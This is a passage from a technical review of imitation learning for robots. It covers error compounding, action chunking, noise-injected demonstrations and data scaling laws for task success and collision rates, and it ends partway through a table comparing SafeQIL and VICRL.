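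In simulations of the construction behind the main theorem, behavior cloning deviated more in rollouts as training continued, even though its held-out error fell. Random actions did better than every learned policy because the robot is stable when its actions don't depend on its state. Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting value, did better than ordinary behavior cloning. They improved further when they executed four or eight actions before responding to the state again.

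For robots that are unstable in open loop, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound on error that grows as 2^T over T steps, up to a cap. It applies to every method that learns only from undisturbed demonstrations, including methods with memory and random choices. However, for runs of 50 steps, the theorem as stated requires at least 37 state dimensions, while an arm with seven joints has 14 if its state consists of each joint's angle and speed. The researchers believe some dependence on dimension is unavoidable, so the result may not carry over to systems with few dimensions.

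### Committing to several actions at once

With action chunking, the policy observes the state once, predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several of them before observing the state again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that this prevents errors from growing exponentially if the robot is stable in open loop and the chunks are long enough. During a chunk, a badly learned reaction can't keep amplifying a deviation, and the robot's own stability has time to shrink it.

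In a variation on the wall example, suppose the robot's deviation would shrink by 10% per step without any reaction, but the learned policy wrongly adds 20% of the deviation it observes. If the policy observes the deviation at every step, g is 1.1. If it instead plans a chunk of actions, it must predict how the deviation will change. Suppose it wrongly predicts that the deviation will halve at each step, so it plans to add 20%, then 10%, then 5% of the initially observed deviation, and so on. The true deviation is then 95% of its starting value after four steps and 64% after eight. With the same errors in reaction and prediction, an initial deviation of 1 mm grows to 97 mm over 48 steps if the policy observes every step, but shrinks to about 0.07 mm if it uses chunks of eight.

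The theorem only requires the policy to be stable on its implicit model of the robot, even if that model is inaccurate. The deviation over a run is then at most a constant times the error on the expert's states, and the constant does not depend on the length of the run. The minimum chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe how stable the system is and how sharply the policy reacts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training does not guarantee this stability, although some training methods might encourage it.

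One experiment tested chunking on a simulated arm that has to hang up a tool, using 100 demonstrations from a trained policy. Carrying out slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply. As the theory implies, predicting many actions but carrying out only the first did not bring the same benefit. The policy observed the full state and the expert was deterministic, so chunking can help even when no information is missing and the demonstrations are consistent. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is unstable in open loop, chunking made performance much worse.

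The wheeled robot doesn't meet the condition either. If it follows a preset list of turning rates, a one-degree heading error persists and the robot drifts further and further sideways. A separate controller that tracks a commanded path could fix this. Chunking also creates a safety risk that the theorem doesn't cover, because the robot can't respond to anything new during a chunk. At ten decisions per second and 1 metre per second, it would drive 80 cm before it could respond to someone stepping in front of it.

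### Learning the slope from disturbed demonstrations

Since demonstrations don't show the expert's slopes, one solution is to give them to the learner directly. *TaSIL* (Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) penalises differences between the learned policy and the expert in their slopes and, if necessary, their higher derivatives, as well as in their actions. For incrementally stable experts, a small training loss on the expert's runs then guarantees a small loss on the learner's own runs. If the set of candidate policies includes the expert's, the bound falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) bounds the largest deviation in a run, which stays below a fixed limit with high probability given enough demonstrations. If that limit is smaller than the safety margin, the policy is safe with at least the same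 probability. This approach is hard to use with human demonstrators because a person with a joystick can't report their slopes, though an engineer can compute them when the expert is a controller.

Adding noise during data collection can reveal the slope without anyone calculating it. In the method that Zhang and colleagues analyse, a computer adds random noise to the expert's actions before the robot carries them out, but records the actions the expert intended. The noise pushes the robot off its path, and the recording shows how the expert responds. Larger disturbances make a wrong slope much easier to detect. In the wall example, a policy whose slope is wrong by 0.2 makes an error of 2 mm when the robot is 1 cm off course, but only 0.02 mm when it is 0.1 mm off course.

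Their guarantee has the form

squared deviation over the run ≤ constant · (T/σ²) · squared action error,

where σ is the size of the noise and the action error is an average over a dataset in which half of the runs are noisy and half are clean. The robot may be unstable in open loop, but its motion and the expert's policy must be smooth, the expert must keep the robot incrementally stable, and σ must stay below a limit that depends on the smoothness. This doesn't contradict the 2^T bound, which assumes undisturbed demonstrations.

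Learning errors and the noise both reach the robot through its actions, so the noise pushes the robot furthest in the directions in which errors grow fastest. It therefore doesn't have to push the robot in every possible direction. The recorded actions must be free of noise, because the policy would otherwise learn to imitate it. Runs without noise are also necessary, because noise shifts the average path of a robot whose motion isn't linear. Zhang and colleagues prove that training only on noisy runs can leave an error that does not disappear as N grows.

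In HalfCheetah, researchers added noise of about 0.4 to the expert's actions, which range from −1 to 1. Training on the noisy actions failed badly, but training on the actions the expert intended improved performance. A single round of noisy data collection did about as well as DAgger and as DART, which adjusts its noise to the learner's errors over several rounds. On a simulated humanoid, it was more reliable than either. These experiments measured task performance, so they don't show how many falls or collisions the noise prevented. Random noise can also be risky during data collection, particularly for a robot handling something delicate or driving close to a wall. Ciftci and colleagues replace random noise with disturbances chosen to push the expert towards danger.

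### How far the worst case describes real robots

Many robot arms are closer to g = 0.9 than to g = 1.1. Their policies often output a target position for the gripper, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there. *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (2023) assumes that low-level controllers make the system incrementally stable, so the largest error in the commands limits how far the arm can deviate. Zhang and colleagues attribute the success of chunking on arms to this. A legged robot that is about to lose its balance lacks this protection if the policy controls the forces directly.

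The assumption of smooth motion is less realistic. When a gripper touches a cup or a foot hits the ground, a tiny difference in position can determine whether contact happens. Neither the lower bound for simple policies nor the guarantee for noisy demonstrations strictly covers such moments, although Zhang and colleagues expect their results to extend to motion that is smooth between contacts. Many safety violations also occur during contact, so engineers particularly need theory that covers it.

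The lower bounds also come from problems constructed to be difficult. They rule out a guarantee for every stable robot and every simple policy, but they don't show that a typical robot behaves this way. A typical set of demonstrations may also contain more information than the construction allows. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that behavior cloning avoids exponential error growth if the expert keeps the robot stable and the recorded states are spread widely enough around its usual path. A person who wobbles and corrects may provide some of this spread by accident, but a very precise controller may provide almost none.

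Errors rarely grow for a whole run. Suppose g is 1.1 only for the ten steps in which the robot passes close to the wall, and the robot begins those steps with no deviation. The deviation then reaches about 16d, compared with 6.5d at g = 0.9. If d falls as 1/√N, the robot needs about six times as many demonstrations to stay within the same margin, rather than the 13,500 times as many it would need if errors grew for the whole run. An engineer can look for stretches where errors grow by starting the trained policy a few centimetres to one side of a recorded path, well away from any real obstacle, and measuring whether the deviation shrinks.

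## How many more demonstrations does it take to cut the failure rate?

In theory, errors can shrink in proportion to 1/N or only to 1/√N, so researchers have to measure how quickly real policies improve by experiment. They train the same kind of policy on datasets of increasing size, run each policy many times and count the runs that fail. Almost all of them count task failures, so the rates below describe runs that missed their goal, whether or not the robot hit anything.

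### Turning an exponent into a number of demonstrations

In many of these experiments the failure rate roughly follows a power law,

failure rate = B · N^(−a),

where N is the number of demonstrations, a is the scaling exponent, and B is a constant that depends on the task and the robot. Taking logarithms gives log(failure rate) = log B − a·log N, which is a straight line with slope −a. Researchers estimate a by fitting this line to a handful of policies trained on different amounts of data.

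Cutting the failure rate by a factor of k takes k^(1/a) times as many demonstrations. The constant B cancels, so the multiplier is the same for a robot that fails in 40% of runs as for one that fails in 4%. But the multiplier is very sensitive to a, because a is in the denominator of the exponent.

In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how the exponent a changes when a task demands more precision. They used a seven-joint arm in ManiSkill3, a physics simulator. In one task, the arm pushes a square peg into a square hole, with clearances from 10 mm down to 4 mm. A scripted controller that knows the exact position of every object supplied the demonstrations. They were used to train a diffusion policy, whose inputs were images from two cameras and the arm's joint angles and gripper position. The table gives the fitted exponents and the resulting multipliers.

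| Clearance | Exponent a | Data needed to halve failures | Data needed to cut failures tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.72 | 2.6 times | 25 times |
| 7 mm | 0.58 | 3.3 times | 53 times |
| 6 mm | 0.49 | 4.1 times | 110 times |
| 5 mm | 0.35 | 7.2 times | 720 times |
| 4 mm | 0.19 | 38 times | about 180,000 times |

Suppose a policy fails in 20% of runs after 200 demonstrations. Getting down to 2% takes about 4,900 demonstrations with the exponent for the 10 mm hole, and about 37 million with the exponent for the 4 mm hole. At one demonstration a minute, 37 million would take 70 years of nonstop work.

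The 37 million figure is too uncertain to take literally. The dataset sizes that Xu and colleagues give as examples run from 200 to 2,000, so the calculation takes a line fitted over a tenfold range and extends it over a 180,000-fold range. Rounding alone makes the result uncertain, since an exponent reported as 0.19 could be 0.185 or 0.195, which would make the multiplier about 250,000 or 130,000. A safer reading is that at 4 mm, collecting more of the same demonstrations had nearly stopped helping.

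Xu and colleagues also report an intercept for each line but don't state the base of their logarithms. With natural logarithms, the intercept for the 10 mm hole would imply a failure rate of about 350% at 200 demonstrations. The slope is the same in any base, so the missing base doesn't affect the multipliers in the table.

The other two tasks show the same pattern with lower exponents. When the arm stacks one slender block on another, the exponent a falls from 0.26 for a base 20 mm wide to 0.06 for one 8 mm wide. When it rolls a ball through a circular target, a falls from 0.50 for a target radius of 200 mm to 0.07 for a radius of 35 mm. The ball policy received the exact state instead of images, and its expert was a controller trained by reinforcement learning, so the pattern does not depend on cameras or scripted experts. Only two of the 16 fitted exponents exceed 0.5, the value that corresponds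 to 1/√N.

### A limit that more data does not move

Xu and colleagues summarise these results in a second formula. For a chosen success rate, the number of demonstrations needed at precision P is

log N = m/(P − c) + n,

where m, n and c are fitted constants. P is the clearance for the peg, half the width of the base for the blocks, and the radius of the target for the ball, so a smaller P means a harder task. As P approaches c, the required N grows without limit. They call c the limit precision, and for the peg task it comes out at 2.35 mm.

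Halving the distance between P and c squares the multiplier. If a 10 mm clearance takes 10 times as many demonstrations as a very loose hole, the formula gives multipliers of 100 at about 6.2 mm and 10,000 at about 4.3 mm. A slightly tighter fit could therefore require disproportionately more demonstrations.

The limit isn't a fixed property of the peg and the hole. Xu and colleagues changed one part of the system at a time and fitted c again:

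| Change to the peg task | Limit precision c |
|---|---|
| None | 2.35 mm |
| Wrist camera removed | 3.85 mm |
| Expert inserts the peg in one movement | 1.27 mm |
| Only the positions of the objects vary | 1.00 mm |

The wrist camera shows the gap between peg and hole up close. Without this view, the policy often lacks the information needed to choose the right action.

More surprisingly, the less reliable expert gave the lower limit. The original, cautious expert stopped at the entrance to the hole and made two small corrections before pushing, and at 5 mm clearance it succeeded in about 98% of attempts. The replacement pushed the peg straight in and succeeded in only about half, and the policy was trained on those successes alone. Xu and colleagues attribute the result to ambiguity. When the peg is at the entrance, the cautious expert may be about to correct or about to push, and the policy's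 observations do not reliably show which. The direct expert's actions are easier to predict from the images. In a simulator the discarded attempts use only computing time, but on a real robot half of the recordings would end in a failed insertion, and some of those might damage the peg or the arm.

The result in the last row of the table has a less interesting explanation, which is that the task itself is easier. The original task also varies the orientations and sizes of the objects, as well as the size and position of the hole, and this version removes that variety.

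A flat curve can also come from a model that is too small. In the ball task, Xu and colleagues first used a standard-sized network, and its success rate stayed low and did not improve predictably with more data. A straight line explained only 22% of the variation in its results (R² = 0.22). With a network four times as wide, R² rose to 0.99. An engineer who had tested only the smaller network might have concluded that the task needed far more demonstrations.

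### How much weight the precision law can bear

The evidence that a falls as the tolerance tightens is fairly strong, because a fell each time the tolerance was tightened in all three tasks. There is much less evidence for the formula with c.

Some of its inputs are extrapolated. For each point, Xu and colleagues used the power law fitted at a given clearance to calculate how many demonstrations would give 50%, 70% or 90% success. At 4 mm, going from 50% to 90% success means cutting the failure rate to a fifth, which takes about 4,800 times as much data. Even if 200 demonstrations had been enough for 50%, 90% would require about 950,000, hundreds of times the size of the largest dataset they mention.

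A single value of c fits all three success rates, but this is weaker support for the formula than they claim, because the three dataset sizes at each clearance come from the same straight line. If the formula fits two of the success rates with the same c, it must also fit the third. All four values of c are also below 4 mm, the tightest clearance they describe, so they never tested whether a policy fails at its supposed limit.

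The way they scored each policy probably makes the slopes too steep. They tested it repeatedly during training, with 100 runs each time, and reported the average of its three best results. Suppose they tested a policy at 20 points in training and its true success rate was 50% throughout. Chance alone would lift the average of the best three to about 57%. A 95% confidence interval that treats these as 300 ordinary test runs, as theirs does, would extend from about 52% to 63% and miss the true rate. The distortion is proportionally larger for good policies. A true failure rate of 5% would be reported as about 2%, so the failure rate would seem to fall faster than it really does, and cutting it would take more demonstrations than the table suggests.

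Each point also comes from a single training run, because one run takes about 20 hours on a data-centre graphics processor. A second run on the same demonstrations could have given a different success rate. All the experiments were in simulation, and Xu and colleagues name tests on physical robots as the next step.

### One training run can mislead

Adding demonstrations can greatly reduce the failure rate. Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?*, trained policies for a simulated humanoid with a five-fingered hand. The robot picks up a small parcel, turns it by 90 degrees and slides it into a compartment with 10 mm to spare on each side. The policy failed in 73 of 100 test runs when trained on 50 demonstrations, 56 when trained on 100, and none when trained on 297.

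The perfect score with 297 demonstrations may owe as much to a lucky start as to the extra demonstrations, although three policies are too few to tell. The failure rate fell from 73% to 56% when the data doubled, which corresponds to a power law with an exponent of 0.38. That power law predicts 63% success at 297 demonstrations, so the jump to 100% looks like a threshold. However, Enwerem and colleagues trained two more policies on the same 297 demonstrations, changing only the random numbers with which the network starts, and these policies succeeded in 70% and 62% of runs.

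More demonstrations also helped little when the robot had to work faster. The demonstrations covered speeds from half to twice normal for everything after the robot had the parcel in its hand. At double speed, the policies trained on 50, 100 and 297 demonstrations succeeded in 46%, 44% and 53% of runs, while the expert succeeded in 84%. Of the 47 failures with the largest dataset, 35 were misaligned insertions. Thin coverage may be part of the explanation, because the speeds were spread evenly over the range and only about 20 of the 297 demonstrations would be at 1.9 times normal speed or faster. Even so, an exponent measured at one speed may not hold at another, even if the demonstrations include both.

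### More places or more repetitions?

The power laws for the peg apply to a robot that stays in one setting. A robot that has to work in unfamiliar kitchens and offices also fails because of lighting, furniture and objects it has never seen, and more demonstrations from the same kitchen don't include those.

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* separates the effects of variety and quantity. The researchers recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with a hand-held gripper and tested their policies in over 15,000 runs on real robots. The main tasks were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. They trained policies in 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 environments, each with its own object, and tested them in eight new environments with new objects. The shortfall from a perfect score followed a power law in the number of environments.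 Across their experiments with environments and objects, the exponents ranged from 0.446 to 0.844, so halving the shortfall takes between 2.3 and 4.7 times as many environments or objects.

The score did not follow such a law as the number of demonstrations grew. With 8, 16 and 32 environments, it stopped improving at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or about 50 per environment. With 64 objects spread over 16 environments, the researchers increased the total from 64 to 6,400 demonstrations, and the score again leveled off at about 800. More environments helped even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same.

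The score gives partial credit for each stage of the task, so it isn't a success rate. In the water task, a score of 0.92 corresponded to 85% success. Each line is based on only six points, too few to show whether the shortfall would level off above zero. The researchers predict that placing the mouse with a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 environments, 37 times as many as they had, but they didn't test this. At 50 demonstrations per environment, that would be nearly 60,000 demonstrations.

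*Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) collected results from 327 papers, which allows a rough check on how typical these exponents are. Across 131 experiments that varied the amount of data, the mean exponent was 0.276 and the median 0.217. At the median, halving the errors takes about 24 times as much data. The mean was 0.389 for tasks the robot had trained on, which would require about 6 times as much data, and 0.155 for unfamiliar tasks, which would require about 87 times as much. Adding environments may give higher exponents because each one brings new variety, whereas many of these experiments only added demonstrations.

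There are reasons for some caution about their averages. They considered only exponents between 0 and 1, which excludes experiments where extra data made the policy worse. Their formula also includes a constant for errors that more data can't remove, so the multipliers apply only to the errors above that constant. Finally, they accepted experiments with as few as three dataset sizes. A formula with three free constants can usually fit three points exactly, so a good fit in those experiments is weak evidence for a power law.

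A more practical use of these curves is to decide what to record next. Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, fitted separate power laws for different kinds of variation, such as lighting, camera position, table height and clutter. To get the curve for lighting, they removed all demonstrations with unusual lighting, put them back in stages and trained a policy at each stage. The curve predicts how much adding demonstrations of that kind would help. Fitting the curves requires many training runs but no new recordings.

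In five simulated tasks, Zha and colleagues used the curves to choose 100 additional demonstrations, and the policies then succeeded in 66.9% of runs on average. Spreading the same number evenly over all kinds of variation gave 55.4%, so choosing with the curves led to about a quarter fewer failures. In one task, in which the arm uses a tool to pull a cube, success with the even spread fell from 62.7% after 20 extra demonstrations to 56.6% after 100. Each policy had roughly 4,000 test runs, so chance in testing can hardly explain that drop, though a difference between training runs could. On real robots the method raised success by up to 26 percentage points, but each policy had only about 15 test runs, so both the curves and the gains are much less certain.

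### Can other data replace demonstrations of the task?

Pretraining means training a network on a large set of other data before adapting it to a task with demonstrations. The data can be ordinary images and text, or recordings of other robots doing other tasks.

Pretraining on images already contributes to some of the results above. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, the part of the network that processes images had learned from a large image collection before training on robot demonstrations. The same network, trained from scratch on about 1,800 demonstrations of the water task, scored 0.03 instead of 0.90. A demonstration count therefore means little unless we also know what the network had learned beforehand.

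*A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these experiments to test pretraining on robot data. A VLA, or vision-language-action model, takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Wu, Lu and colleagues pretrained their model, LingBot-VLA, on about 20,000 hours of recordings of people remotely controlling nine types of two-armed robots. They also pretrained versions on less data, starting at 3,000 hours, and adapted each version to 25 tasks. Success rose steadily up to 20,000 hours with no sign of levelling off, and the trend was broadly the same for the three types of robot they compared.

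This shows that robot pretraining can raise success rates, but not how many demonstrations it saves. In a comparison on eight tasks by Wu and colleagues, LingBot-VLA did better with 80 demonstrations per task than another model, π0.5, did with 130. The two models also differ in design, so we can't attribute the saving of 50 demonstrations per task to the pretraining data alone.

How closely the pretraining data matches the robot seems to matter, as well as how much of it there is. Another rival, GR00T N1.6, succeeded in 14.3% of runs on a robot that was common in its pretraining data, but in only 3 to 6% on the other three. Even the best of these models failed in most runs. LingBot-VLA averaged 17% success and π0.5 13% over 100 tasks and four types of robot, with 130 demonstrations for each task on each robot.

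In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of general pretraining more cleanly. They attached the same untrained action network to vision-language models of different sizes, then trained only the action network on demonstrations. The table shows the success rates on two sets of simulated tabletop tasks, one that tests whether the robot follows the instruction and one with long sequences of steps. The smaller model has 2 billion parameters and the larger one has 552 billion.

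| Demonstrations per task | Instruction tasks, 2 billion | Instruction tasks, 552 billion | Long tasks, 2 billion | Long tasks, 552 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.4% | 77.4% | 24.0% | 62.2% |
| 10 | 55.0% | 87.8% | 56.0% | 75.0% |
| 25 | 85.2% | 97.6% | 69.6% | 84.6% |
| 50 | 85.6% | 95.4% | 82.4% | 86.8% |

On the instruction tasks, the larger model did slightly better with 10 demonstrations than the smaller one did with 50. On the long tasks, it did about as well with 25 demonstrations as the smaller model did with 50. With 50 demonstrations, a model with 8 billion parameters did as well on the long tasks as the one with 552 billion.

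Better pretraining seems to lower the initial failure rate more than it steepens the curve. Between 5 and 50 demonstrations, failures on the instruction tasks fell with an exponent of about 0.62 for the smaller model and 0.69 for the larger. On the long tasks, the exponents were about 0.64 and 0.46. These estimates are rough because they use only the first and last rows. If they are right, pretraining helps most when demonstrations are scarce, but it does not make the last few percent of failures any easier to remove.

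Yu and colleagues also compared three policies on a real two-armed robot that plugs in a phone charger. The policy with the small model succeeded in 4 of 10 runs, and the one with the largest model succeeded in 9. The third policy was built on π0.5, which had learned from large amounts of robot data, and it succeeded in 8. Robot data may have made up for much of the difference in size. But with ten runs each, the 95% confidence intervals are about 17 to 69% for 4 successes and 49 to 94% for 8, so the real difference between those two policies could be small.

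### Why a falling failure rate can hide a constant collision rate

None of these researchers report how often the robot collided at different dataset sizes. In the peg task, a run counts as a success even if the arm rams the rim of the hole before sliding the peg in. Enwerem and colleagues recorded contact forces and used them to explain failures, but did not compare them between datasets.

Wu and colleagues came closer, because they ended a trial when the robot collided or did something else that threatened safety. But they scored the trial by the steps completed by then, so a collision looks the same in their results as repeated failures to grasp a cup. Yu and colleagues mention that the charger policy with the small model triggered several safety stops because the robot's arms came too close to something, while the largest model triggered none. They don't give the number of stops, and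 25 runs without a stop are still compatible with a rate of about one stop in ten runs.

The missing counts matter because a success rate can improve along a convincing power law while the collision rate stays the same. Suppose a robot collides in 3% of its runs and drops the object or runs out of time in another 27%, for a total failure rate of 30%. If the harmless failures fall with an exponent of 0.72, as for the loosest hole, and collisions don't fall at all, ten times as many demonstrations would reduce harmless failures to 5.1% of runs and total failures to 8.1%.

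If an engineer measured the total failure rate at 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the original data, a power law with an exponent of 0.57 would fit almost perfectly (R² = 0.998). The fit would not show that collisions had grown from a tenth of all failures to more than a third. Collisions could also fall faster than other failures, for instance if they come from large early mistakes that the first few extra demonstrations correct. Engineers have to count collisions separately to tell these cases apart.

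## Do collisions keep falling as the data grows?

Jeon and colleagues trained behavior cloning policies for driving on between 100 and 80,000 scenes of recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, and counted collisions at different dataset sizes. Each scene lasts 9 seconds, so the training sets range from 15 minutes to 200 hours. Each scene supplies the recorded motion of about seven vehicles, so the largest training set holds roughly 542,000 demonstrations.

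At each dataset size, the researchers trained three policies from different random starting points and tested them in a simulator on scenes none of them had trained on. The table gives the average rates, with the spread across the three policies after the ± sign.

| Training scenes | Hit another vehicle | Left the road | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.3 ± 1.1% | 35.2 ± 3.0% | 30.2% |
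| 500 | 11.1 ± 1.8% | 15.6 ± 3.3% | 52.1% |
| 1,000 | 10.7 ± 2.4% | 11.4 ± 1.1% | 54.3% |
| 5,000 | 7.3 ± 0.7% | 8.6 ± 1.3% | 57.3% |
| 10,000 | 7.3 ± 1.9% | 6.7 ± 0.8% | 61.5% |
| 20,000 | 6.0 ± 0.2% | 7.7 ± 3.0% | 70.9% |
| 40,000 | 7.1 ± 3.6% | 6.9 ± 1.0% | 56.6% |
| 80,000 | 7.3 ± 1.5% | 6.5 ± 0.3% | 58.7% |

As the data grew to 5,000 scenes, the collision rate fell by a factor of 2.5 and the rate of leaving the road by a factor of 4, while the share of drives that missed the goal fell only by a factor of 1.6. Measuring only missed goals would have understated this early gain in safety. But the collision rate stayed at 7.3% when another 75,000 scenes were added.

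### How firm is the evidence for a plateau?

The fall from 18.3% to 7.3% over a fiftyfold increase in data corresponds to a power law with an exponent of

log(18.3/7.3) / log(50) ≈ 0.23.

This line also fits the rate at 1,000 scenes almost exactly. Extended to 80,000 scenes, it predicts a collision rate of about 3.8%, roughly half of what Jeon and colleagues measured. The same calculation for leaving the road gives an exponent of 0.36 and predicts a rate of 3.2%, about half of the measured 6.5%.

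The collision figures alone are weaker evidence than they look, because each is an average over only three policies. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the average at 80,000 scenes is about 3.6% to 11%, which just includes the predicted 3.8%. The off-road figures are much stronger evidence, with an interval at 80,000 scenes of about 5.8% to 7.2%. Even if the true off-road rate at 5,000 scenes were 11.8%, the top of its own interval, the line from 100 scenes through that point would predict 5.4% at 80,000 scenes, still below that interval.

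There is no good evidence that collisions rose again after 20,000 scenes. The increase of 1.3 percentage points is smaller than the spread at 80,000 scenes, and the very small spread at 20,000 may be due to chance, since it comes from only three policies. Jeon and colleagues describe a curve that levels off at about 20,000 scenes.

### What reinforcement learning achieved on the same scenes

They also trained policies by reinforcement learning, in which a policy practises in the simulator and changes its behaviour according to a reward. These policies hit another vehicle in 9.1% of cases when trained on 100 scenes and in 2.3% when trained on 10,000. They left the road in 3.4% of cases and reached the goal in 98.9%.

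Unavoidable collisions in the test scenes can't fully explain the plateau at 7%, because the reinforcement learning policy got down to 2.3%. The reinforcement learning network was also slightly smaller than the behavior cloning network (1.2 million parameters against 1.4 million), so a network of about that size can represent much safer driving.

The comparison does not show that reinforcement learning is safer than behavior cloning given the same data, because behavior cloning only learns from the demonstrations in each scene, while reinforcement learning also practises driving there. With 10,000 scenes, this practice totalled a billion steps, or about three years of driving at ten steps a second. The amount of practice also grew tenfold between the smallest and the largest set of scenes, so the fall from 9.1% to 2.3% may be due as much to the extra practice as to the variety of scenes.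 The policies were also tested in the same simulator they had practised in, where their early collisions did no harm.

### Did the network or the training run out before the data did?

Jeon and colleagues used a network with 1.4 million parameters for every dataset size in the behavior cloning experiments. A network that is too small can flatten the curve, as it did in Xu and colleagues' ball task. The reinforcement learning result doesn't rule out this explanation, because a network that can represent safe driving may still be too small to reproduce the varied habits of half a million human drivers.

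Training also grew more slowly than the data. Based on the reported number of updates, the network went through the smallest dataset about 230 times, the 5,000-scene dataset about 60 times and the largest about 13 times. Thirteen passes may well be enough, but the policies trained on the smallest and largest datasets differ in the number of passes as well as the number of scenes.

Policies trained on 100 scenes collided in 12.5% of cases on those scenes and 18.3% on new ones. With 5,000 or more training scenes, the two rates nearly match, and at 80,000 they are 7.6% and 7.3% respectively. Unfamiliar roads and traffic therefore can't explain most of the remaining collisions. Even within familiar scenes, however, covariate shift can still take the policies into states that no recorded driver reached.

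The actions in the training data may introduce further errors. The Waymo data contain positions but not steering or acceleration, so Jeon and colleagues calculated each action from the change between consecutive positions. An engineer could replay these calculated actions in the simulator and count the collisions. Any collisions would set a minimum for the policy's collision rate that more data of the same kind could not lower.

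Other researchers have varied the model as well as the amount of data. Jeon and colleagues report that Baniodeh and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws of motion forecasting and planning*, looked for the best model size for a given amount of computation, and found that performance on recorded data was more closely aligned with performance in simulation than earlier work had suggested. Naumann and colleagues (2025), in *Data scaling laws for end-to-end autonomous driving*, trained a driving network on datasets of 16 to 8,192 hours, and also studied larger models and extra camera inputs. Jeon and colleagues' plateau comes from a single small network size, so the 7% does not establish a general limit for behavior cloning.

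*Preliminary investigation into data scaling laws for imitation learning-based end-to-end autonomous driving* (Zheng et al., 2024) found that adding rare scenarios was more effective than adding scenes drawn at random. The content of the data is therefore a possible cause of the plateau.

### Careful drivers seldom record a near-collision

Careful experts rarely come close to a collision, so their demonstrations contain few examples of how to recover from a near-collision. In the Waymo scenes that Jeon and colleagues used, more than 80% of the recorded drives were nearly straight or showed no pronounced turn. Reversing made up less than 1%.

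If near-collisions were only rare in the data, collisions would fall slowly as the data grew, but they would keep falling. Suppose one recorded state in a thousand is a near-collision. The dataset of 5,000 scenes has 2.1 million recorded states, so it would contain about 2,100 near-collisions, and the dataset of 80,000 scenes would contain about 34,000. A policy trained on 16 times as many examples of a situation should handle it better.

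Rare states could still produce a plateau in two ways. First, a network of fixed size has to divide its capacity. Near-collisions would make up 0.1% of the training loss at every dataset size, so slightly improving predictions in ordinary traffic reduces the loss more than greatly improving them in dangerous traffic. Second, some states are missing from the data altogether. If a driver always brakes early, even 80,000 scenes won't show how to swerve at the last moment. Spencer and colleagues' argument applies here, since only an expert's action in those states would provide the missing information.

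Jeon and colleagues used linear probes to see what their policies had learned about other vehicles. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some fact from a network's internal activity. Theirs predicted where a neighbouring vehicle would be one to four seconds later, on a grid of squares 12.5 metres wide. If a probe predicts this better from the network's activity than from its raw inputs, the network has computed something about where the other vehicle is going.

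For behavior cloning, this advantage grew until about 10,000 scenes and then levelled off, much like the collision rate. More data helped the network disregard vehicles that would stay far away, but the network did not clearly distinguish approaching vehicles from others nearby. Even at its best, the probe had an F1 score below 10%. This score accounts for both missed positions and false alarms, and a perfect probe would score 100%.

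Before collisions, the policy's information about the relevant area came very late. The probe's signal was weak and spread out four, three and two seconds ahead, and became concentrated around the car only in the last second. A car travelling at 36 kilometres an hour needs about 1.4 seconds to stop even with hard braking, so one second is often too little warning.

That finding is consistent with a shortage of near-collision data, but it is not strong evidence for one. Jeon and colleagues looked at the run-up to collisions, where avoidance by definition failed. To show that late prediction causes collisions, they would also have to examine near misses and find that the network reacted earlier in those cases. The probes are also coarse, and a policy could use information about other vehicles in a form that a linear classifier can't detect.

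Jeon and colleagues tested cause and effect more directly by changing the network's internal prediction for one neighbouring vehicle and then using a second probe to read the car's own plan. In some scenes they corrected a wrong prediction, and in others they made the neighbour appear to be heading into the car's path. The plan changed in 36 of 59 scenes. This suggests that the policy can often plan around a danger once it predicts one, though the changes were in plans read from the network, not in completed drives.

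Another test removed the other vehicles from the scene. The policies left the road more often, even though an empty road should be easier to drive on. Nearly all the training scenes contain other vehicles, so the policies had probably come to rely on traffic as a cue. The effect shrank as the dataset grew, as one would expect for a situation that is rare in the data but not absent.

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that add dangerous scenes to the training data and count collisions. Zheng and colleagues' result is one example. In another, the planner in *CriticalScenes* collided about half as often after training on generated dangerous scenes. These results help with choosing which scenes to add, but they don't show that a lack of dangerous scenes caused the plateau in Jeon and colleagues' experiment.

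### Larger datasets can contain more conflicting demonstrations

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) found that safety generally became worse as the number of human demonstrations grew. They attribute this to changes in how people solved the task, since people's habits may change as they record more demonstrations.

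The demonstrations were recorded from people steering simulated robots with a keyboard. In one task, a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, and in another, a car had to push an object to a target. The demonstrators never broke a safety constraint. The learners received the demonstrations and could also practise in the simulator, which rewarded progress on the task but gave no signal about safety.

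Their own method, SafeQIL, estimates the long-term value of each action. A classifier predicts whether a state resembles the demonstrated ones. If it doesn't, the robot receives a penalty instead of the task reward, and training pushes the estimated value below that of a matched demonstration state. The robot should therefore choose actions that lead back to familiar states. They compared SafeQIL with several other methods, including VICRL, which is designed to infer the hidden safety constraints from the demonstrations. The table shows the safety cost, which is the total penalty for constraint violations, averaged over three training runs, with lower values being safer.

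| Demonstrations | SafeQIL, reaching a goal | VICRL, reaching a goal | SafeQIL, pushing | VICRL, pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 34.2 ± 2.7 | 63.0 ± 10.8 | 57.2 ± 30.0 | 55.8 ± 71.5 |
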